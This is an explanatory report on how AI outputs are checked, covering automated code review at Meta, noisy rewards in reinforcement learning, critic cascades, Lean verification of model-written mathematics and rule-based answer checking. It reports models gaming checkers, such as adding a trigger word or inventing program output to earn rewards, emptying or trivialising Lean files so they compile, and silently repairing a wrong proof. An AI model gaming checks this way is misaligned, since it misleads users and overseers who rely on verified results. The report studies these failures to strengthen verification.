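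At Meta, an automated system approves and merges some code changes without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that a change must first get a low score from a model that predicts risk. A language model must then match every part of the change to a listed safe category, such as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk rules out automatic approval. Like the proof-required rule, the system requires positive evidence of safety, although a model's confidence is far weaker evidence than a proof.

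The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of this difference comes from which changes were chosen. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes that the risk model scores as riskiest account for 60% of those that cause incidents, so they cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even before review. The number of bugs the reviewer catches therefore can't be inferred from the low incident rate.

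### When verdicts become rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers each question several times, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The checker may be a critic, but it is often a program that runs tests or compares the answer with a key, and these programs also make errors. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer a checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

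False alarms do less harm in training than in code review, partly because they don't use up anyone's attention. When the checker rejects a right answer, the model loses one good example, which other right answers can usually make up for. Accepting a wrong answer is worse, because training then makes that kind of answer more common and it earns still more reward. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train a separate reviewer for developers. They also worry that a model trained on rewards from a single critic would become overly cautious or adopt an odd style.

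How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause it, as Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey. *Random* errors affect right and wrong answers at fixed rates, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − false alarm rate, and a wrong answer earns an average equal to the miss rate. The model learns from the difference:

J = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate.

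For the invented critic with a 30% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, J is 0.65, so the signal is 65% as strong as it would be with a perfect checker. Theory predicts that the model will still learn, but more slowly, if J is above zero, learn nothing at zero, and get worse below zero. In one of the surveyed experiments, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

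Some models are less robust. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. Slower learning can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed. Random misses seem to do more harm than random false alarms. In a programming experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

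### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Systematic* errors depend on some feature of the answer or the question. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors by building them into a checker used to train models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Models trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model learned to open with that word and still worked out the sum, but once nearly every answer earned a reward, the rewards provided little signal for improving its accuracy.

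With "python" as the trigger word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write out a Python program and make up the program's output, and the checker rewarded the invented number. The model could instead have inserted the word into a normal solution.

The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become common. The checker's initial miss rate did not predict the damage well. A checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides, and so missed more, caused only a plateau.

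Models find such triggers without researchers planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with another language model as its judge, and report that 94% of the trained model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Systematic false alarms tend to do less harm, because the model can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. Still, in another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, correcting the false alarms of an ordinary rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

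The model cannot control some systematic errors, such as a wrong entry in the answer key. These errors do gradual damage or hardly any. In one experiment, the wrong entries were mistakes the model had made, much like errors it might share with a critic. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In another experiment, incomplete tests inflated the rewards during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

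Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used it. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Its training data may already have included the benchmark's problems, so experiments with this model can make a bad checker look harmless.

It is also unclear whether a checker's miss rate rises during training. Critics miss more errors from stronger answerers. Checkers with an answer key may likewise miss more errors as the model improves, but Gupta and Joshi consider this only a hypothesis.

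### Whether errors average out within a group

These training methods usually compare several answers to the same question. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average, so a group whose answers all get the same reward provides no such signal. Expecting occasional checking errors to average out across a group of eight answers assumes that the errors are independent.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to mathematics problems. The correlation between checking errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight such answers carry only as much information about the checker's errors as

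8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A plausible reason is that a checker that can't interpret a square root in one answer will fail on it in the other seven as well.

Differences between questions could also produce a correlation, as differences between errors do in Han's formula. If a checker never erred on half of the questions and erred independently half the time on the rest, the correlation would be 0.33. Xin did not separate these explanations or train a model with the checkers, so the effect on training remains a conjecture. The effect may be small, because when Xin compared four rule-based checkers, any two disagreed in at most 0.83% of groups about whether some answer was above or below its group's average.

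### Training a student on a critic's verdicts

Critics can also select training examples. In a *cascade*, a cheap model (the student) answers every question, a critic checks the answers, and a more expensive model (the teacher) replaces the ones the critic rejects. Retraining the student on the resulting answers should make the system cheaper over time, because the teacher would have fewer answers to replace. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, with the correct answers hidden from the critic.

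Before any training, the student got 39% of a set of hard problems wrong. The cheap model gpt-4o-mini, used as critic, missed 42% of these errors, so about 16% of all the questions ended with a wrong answer from the student. The stronger gpt-4.1 missed only about 5% of the errors, but it sent 46% of the questions to the expensive teacher model, which must have included about 15% of the student's correct answers. A cascade is supposed to avoid paying for the expensive model that often.

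In the training experiment, Rajput and colleagues used easier problems and trained the student only on the answers that the critic had rejected, replacing them with the teacher's corrections. The student got worse with every teacher they tried. In the run they tracked most closely, between 14% and 32% of the answers that users would have received were wrong, while the critic's own estimate stayed near 3%. The estimate couldn't reflect these errors because it came from the critic that had accepted them. This result comes from a single training run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

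Rajput and colleagues used only a simulation to study training on *accepted* answers. A simple student learned to sort inputs into ten classes, and the critic accepted everything in one region, which gave it a miss rate of 76%. Training on corrected rejections reduced the student's error rate from 43.8% to 30.4%, but training on the accepted answers as well reduced it only to 35.6%, because some of them were wrong. Rajput and colleagues had expected that these wrong answers might even make the student worse from round to round, but this did not happen.

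They also conjecture that training on corrected rejections can't reduce the error rate users see to zero, because the student never gets corrections for the errors the critic misses. In the simulation, that rate levelled off at about 25%. The conjecture remains untested on language models, since no real student improved.

Using four critics with different blind regions lowered the simulated rate to 14%. Checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth and training on the corrections lowered it only to 22%, because most of the checked answers were outside the blind region. Detecting the problem takes far fewer checks. If 14% of the answers that users receive are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about 28 wrong answers, while an operator relying on the critic's estimate of 3% would expect six.

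## Requiring a proof in practice: formal mathematics and rule checking

Unlike a critic's verdict, a proof checker's acceptance doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked for flaws. Mathematicians now use such checkers on research written by models, and Amazon uses a related method to check chatbots' answers against company policies. In both cases, somebody first has to translate ordinary language into a formal one, and that translation can contain errors.

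### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib, a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Checking a new theorem takes four steps.

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
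2. The author adds a proof, usually as a series of commands such as "simplify" or "apply this lemma". Lean expands these into a complete proof in which every inference is explicit.
3. A small program called the *kernel* goes through the complete proof and confirms that each inference follows the rules of Lean's logic. It rejects the proof if a single one doesn't.
4. The reader asks Lean which assumptions the proof used.

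The last step matters because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, and a false axiom would make anything provable. A reader therefore wants to see no "sorry" and no axioms beyond the three standard ones that proofs in Mathlib rest on.

In Lean, a proof is a kind of function. A proof that n is even whenever n² is even takes a number n and a proof that n² is even, and returns a proof that n is even. The kernel checks from the function's text that it would do this for every n.

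If a file passes these checks, the theorem is proved, no matter who or what wrote the file. A model can make thousands of bad attempts without harm, because the kernel rejects them. However, the kernel can have a *soundness bug*, which lets an invalid proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, mentions one discovered in 2026. Running a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because both would have to accept the same invalid proof.

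Code written by a model needs further checks, because the model may have gotten Lean to accept it without proving the intended theorem. The tool Comparator takes a *challenge file*, which contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and confirms that the submitted file proves exactly that theorem. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended writing challenge files for open problems so that everyone tries to prove the same statement, but warned that the statement itself could be wrong.

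### Which theorem the proof establishes

The 2026 paper *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show why people still have to review formal proofs. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive" when translating it into Lean, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a valid proof that the mistranslated version is false.

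Models produce cruder mismatches when the only requirement is that the file compiles. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system for translating papers into Lean. In its first run, all five files were empty, and an empty file compiles without errors. After the researchers required some content, the system defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "true". When told not to trivialise definitions, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. A later file was complete except for half of the theorem.

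A theorem can also assume what it is supposed to prove. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists 20 entries that are narrower than the textbook results. In 11 of them, the textbook conclusion is part of the definition of the object, so the proof only repeats part of the definition. This is like defining a safe bridge as one with a proof of its safety, then proving that every safe bridge is safe. The library labels these entries and doesn't count them as finished.

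Newer systems do better. *Paper2Lean* (2026) translated 20 research papers on optimisation, and experts judged 473 of the 494 formalised items (96%) faithful to the papers. Lean could not detect that the other 21 were unfaithful.

Requiring a formal proof still leaves a reader to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. This check follows the accept-unless-refuted rule, because the reader compares the two statements and accepts the formal one if they find no mismatch. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so there is less to check, but the reader can still miss something.

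### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Readers of the other manuscripts could only look for errors, so the release involved both rules, requiring proof and accepting what is not refuted.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two depended on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code.

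This is hardly evidence in favour of formal proof. There was only one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would more likely than not have been in one of those. The model may also have managed to formalise mainly the easier or clearer arguments, which would have contained fewer errors anyway.

Three withdrawals also don't show that nearly all the other manuscripts are correct. About 400 manuscripts had no Lean code. If 20 of them contained a fatal error and readers had found only one by the next day, the public record would look much the same as if only one contained a fatal error. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. A company spokesperson described this as an iterative process in which OpenAI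 fixes errors or withdraws the paper.

The same article quotes an association of professional mathematicians, which objected that nobody had asked for the work and urged its colleagues to stop collaborating with OpenAI. If many of them follow this advice, fewer qualified people will check the manuscripts, so fewer errors will be found and the manuscripts will seem more reliable than they are.

Lean code doesn't always cover a manuscript's main result. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Xena post's count of 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the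 code always covered the main result. It had only released code to go with each paper, and some of that code was probably unfinished.

A reader who saw "Lean code included" and concluded that the conjecture had been formally proved would make a soundness error that the kernel did not cause. Xena explains which tests can prevent this error and notes that, a month after the release, nobody had run them systematically on these files.

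### Ten checked results and one dispute

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller set of results, each with a formal proof. The problems range from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised them in Lean. OpenAI states that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

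Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined the files and found no "sorry" and only the three standard axioms. OpenAI had set up Comparator with a second kernel and put the statements in separate files. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a person has to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the code to see what Lean has proved.

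The statement files are harder to read than their length suggests. They contain 218 definitions of their own for 38 theorems, and a reader has to compare each one with the usual meaning of the term. The file on Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics, has only three definitions. The one on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own version of a Turing machine and of the class NP. If its definition of NP were wrong, the theorem would still be proved, but the proof wouldn't show that the problem is hard in the usual sense.

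The dispute concerned Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a von Neumann algebra, from an infinite group of a certain kind, and the conjecture is that the algebra determines the group. OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups lacked a property the conjecture requires, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. The critique also seemed to be machine-written, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line statement and published a verdict. Some people had asked language models which side was right.

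The Lean proof settles more of this dispute than Kallel and El Louadi allow. They confirm that the formal theorem includes the disputed property, defined in the standard way, but they treat as open whether the lemmas used to prove the property apply to the groups that the model constructed. Lean's kernel checks this, and it would have rejected the proof if a lemma had been applied to a group that the lemma doesn't cover. The groups in the formal theorem therefore have the property, and the critique can be right only about the written manuscript.

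Lean can't check whether the file's other definitions are right. For example, the conjecture concerns groups with *property (T)*, a condition on all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces. The file considers only Hilbert spaces up to a certain level in Lean's hierarchy of sizes. This restriction looks harmless, because a countable group that lacks the property already fails the condition on a fairly small space. But only somebody who knows the subject would see this, and the file has 22 such definitions.

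Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this task. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that this version was faithful. At some point a person has to judge whether a formula means what mathematicians had in mind. They conclude that when proofs are easy to check, the work shifts to a small number of experts, whose time doesn't increase with the number of proofs.

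The argument shows that there can be no *proof* that a statement is faithful. It leaves open whether a model can judge the match as reliably as a person, with a miss rate that researchers could measure. People miss mismatches too. Kallel and El Louadi cite Flyspeck, the careful formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. Its bound on the density inside a sphere of radius r has the form π/√18 + c/r. The intended statement had a single constant c for all arrangements of balls, but in the version the project set out to prove, c could differ between arrangements. Either version gives the right limit for any one arrangement as r grows, which may be why the difference was easy to overlook.

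OpenAI labels the August files "agent-reviewed" in its records. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when five mathematicians published a simplified, human-checked version of another OpenAI result the day it was announced, and the result soon entered the literature. A person may still have read the August statements despite the label, and two cases from one company are too few to establish what caused the difference.

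A more practical recommendation is to use the library's definitions wherever they exist, since many people have already examined them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also favour large-scale formalisation but worry about haste. They think a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

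Even if the formal theorem is the intended one, its proof may not be the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The wrong proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a proof of the theorem even though the submitted proof was wrong.

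They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper's argument uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method, and neither bound clearly implies the other.

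Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The weaker lemma was evidently enough for the main result. But Lean has not checked the stronger lemma printed in the paper, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to verify it separately. OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the papers' *results*, which is a narrower claim than saying that every step was checked.

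A model that silently repairs a proof does no harm if the user only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but if a teacher is marking a student's proof, the repair is a soundness error because the system would pass a wrong proof. According to *LeanSide* (2026), which reviews ways of measuring faithfulness, some researchers therefore test whether a system silently changes or repairs what the user wrote.

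Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary mathematical language can be ambiguous in ways that no algorithm can always resolve. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that always works, but it leaves open how often translation fails in practice. When Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as a critic, asking it to look for differences between the lemma and the code, it identified the extra derivative in less than four minutes and cited the relevant lines. They had told it which lemma to examine, so this is weak evidence that it would have found the mismatch unaided.

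### Checking answers against a company's rules

Most questions can't be settled by proving a theorem, but some answers can be checked against written rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this, Amazon's *Automated Reasoning checks*, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. It tests in two stages whether a chatbot's answer follows from a policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds.

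1. Before any questions arrive, a language model translates the policy into logical rules. Experts can inspect, test and correct them.
2. For each answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A *solver*, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

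The system accepts an answer only if the conclusion must be true. If the conclusion might be true or false, the solver produces an example of each. If the three translations disagree, the system by default rejects the answer as ambiguous.

In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. Entry costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a reduced price, although this lowers the discount. Spending $9 on 15 credits brings the total to just under $35.34. The solver found this combination, but two Claude models from 2025, acting as judges, accepted the chatbot's answer.

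Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.2%, defined as one minus the share of *all* answers that the system wrongly accepts, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The table gives the results for 1,566 verdicts on 522 answers, using rules that no human had corrected. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how far a user could trust an accepted answer.

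| Method | Valid answers accepted (of 1,047) | Other answers accepted (of 519) | Soundness as defined by Bayless and colleagues | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations must agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 7.4% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 6.2% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistent responses | 746 | 78 | 95.0% | 9.5% |
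| RefChecker, which compares claims with references | 917 | 245 | 84.4% | 21.1% |

The strictest version rejected 884 of the 1,047 valid answers, a false alarm rate of 84%. Its miss rate was only 2.5%, but because it accepted so few valid answers, about one in 14 of the answers it accepted was wrong. Requiring three matching translations halved the number of valid answers accepted without making an accepted answer any more likely to be correct. When three ordinary model judges had to agree, the answers they accepted were almost as likely to be correct, and they accepted nearly twice as many valid answers.

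If the solver works correctly, the 13 wrong acceptances must come from errors in translating the policy or the answer. The three translations don't protect against a mistake in the policy rules, because all three rely on the same rules.

The formal method had a clearer advantage when the answerer could try again. Bayless and colleagues let a model revise rejected answers up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. The set included 14 questions that the policies don't answer, so a checker should never accept an answer to them. Automated Reasoning checks accepted one. The three model judges accepted nine, and three other methods based on language models accepted all 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that a formal check is less likely to accept a bad answer after repeated attempts. This matters because repeated attempts can find a checker's errors, just as a model can learn to trigger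 them in training.

Having experts correct the rules also helped. After they spent several hours on the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the checker accepted 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from two. With only 18 wrong answers, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, and the experts had used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

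Some of the problems came from the policy itself. One rule denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, but a later section makes an exception for those denied boarding. The first translation missed the exception, so the rules contradicted each other and the system reported the situation as impossible. The policy also offers refunds after a five-hour delay without making clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim. The airline has to decide what that sentence means before it can be translated faithfully.

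### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Without formal rules, a system can still ask for evidence both for and against a claim. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) introduces *bilateral evaluation*, in which the system asks a language model whether it can verify a claim and, in a separate query, whether it can refute it. The system asks each question several times and takes the majority verdict.

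There are four possible outcomes, apart from replies that contain no usable verdict. If a user treated "verified" as a proof and "refuted" as a valid objection, the two acceptance rules would handle them as follows:

| Model can verify the claim | Model can refute the claim | Accept unless refuted | Require proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept | Accept |
| No | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| No | No | Accept | Reject |
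| Yes | Yes | Reject | Accept |

The rules disagree only in the last two rows. Allen and colleagues illustrate the third row with the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model couldn't verify it, because people had lived there for millennia, and couldn't refute it, because it is accurate from a European perspective. The fourth row can't occur with genuine proofs and refutations, since no claim is both true and false. When it occurs with a language model, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

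Allen and colleagues have the system abstain in both cases. They tested it on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, one based on difficult science questions and the other on short factual ones. In an extended version of the paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) report that macro-F1 was about 6 percentage points higher than when the model gave a single verdict. The score covers only the pairs the system didn't abstain on, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard ones.

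They also applied the method to 940 statements about medicines, 228 that the system was given and 712 that it inferred from them. It flagged 92 contradictions, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The system uses a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. In ordinary logic it does, so a single contradiction would have made the whole collection useless. The method can flag a false inference only if the model's own answers contradict it. If the model wrongly classified a dangerous drug as safe, it would verify the claim and fail to refute it, and the method would flag nothing. Gorbett and colleagues' test with pairs of opposite claims has the same limitation.

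The sound and complete reasoning in the title refers to the logical steps between claims, not the model's verdicts on them. Allen and colleagues prove that these steps remain valid whatever verdicts the model gives, even random ones, as long as the verdict on each claim stays the same. The system therefore stores its first verdict on each claim and reuses it, so if the model wrongly verifies a claim once, every later inference that uses the claim relies on that mistake.
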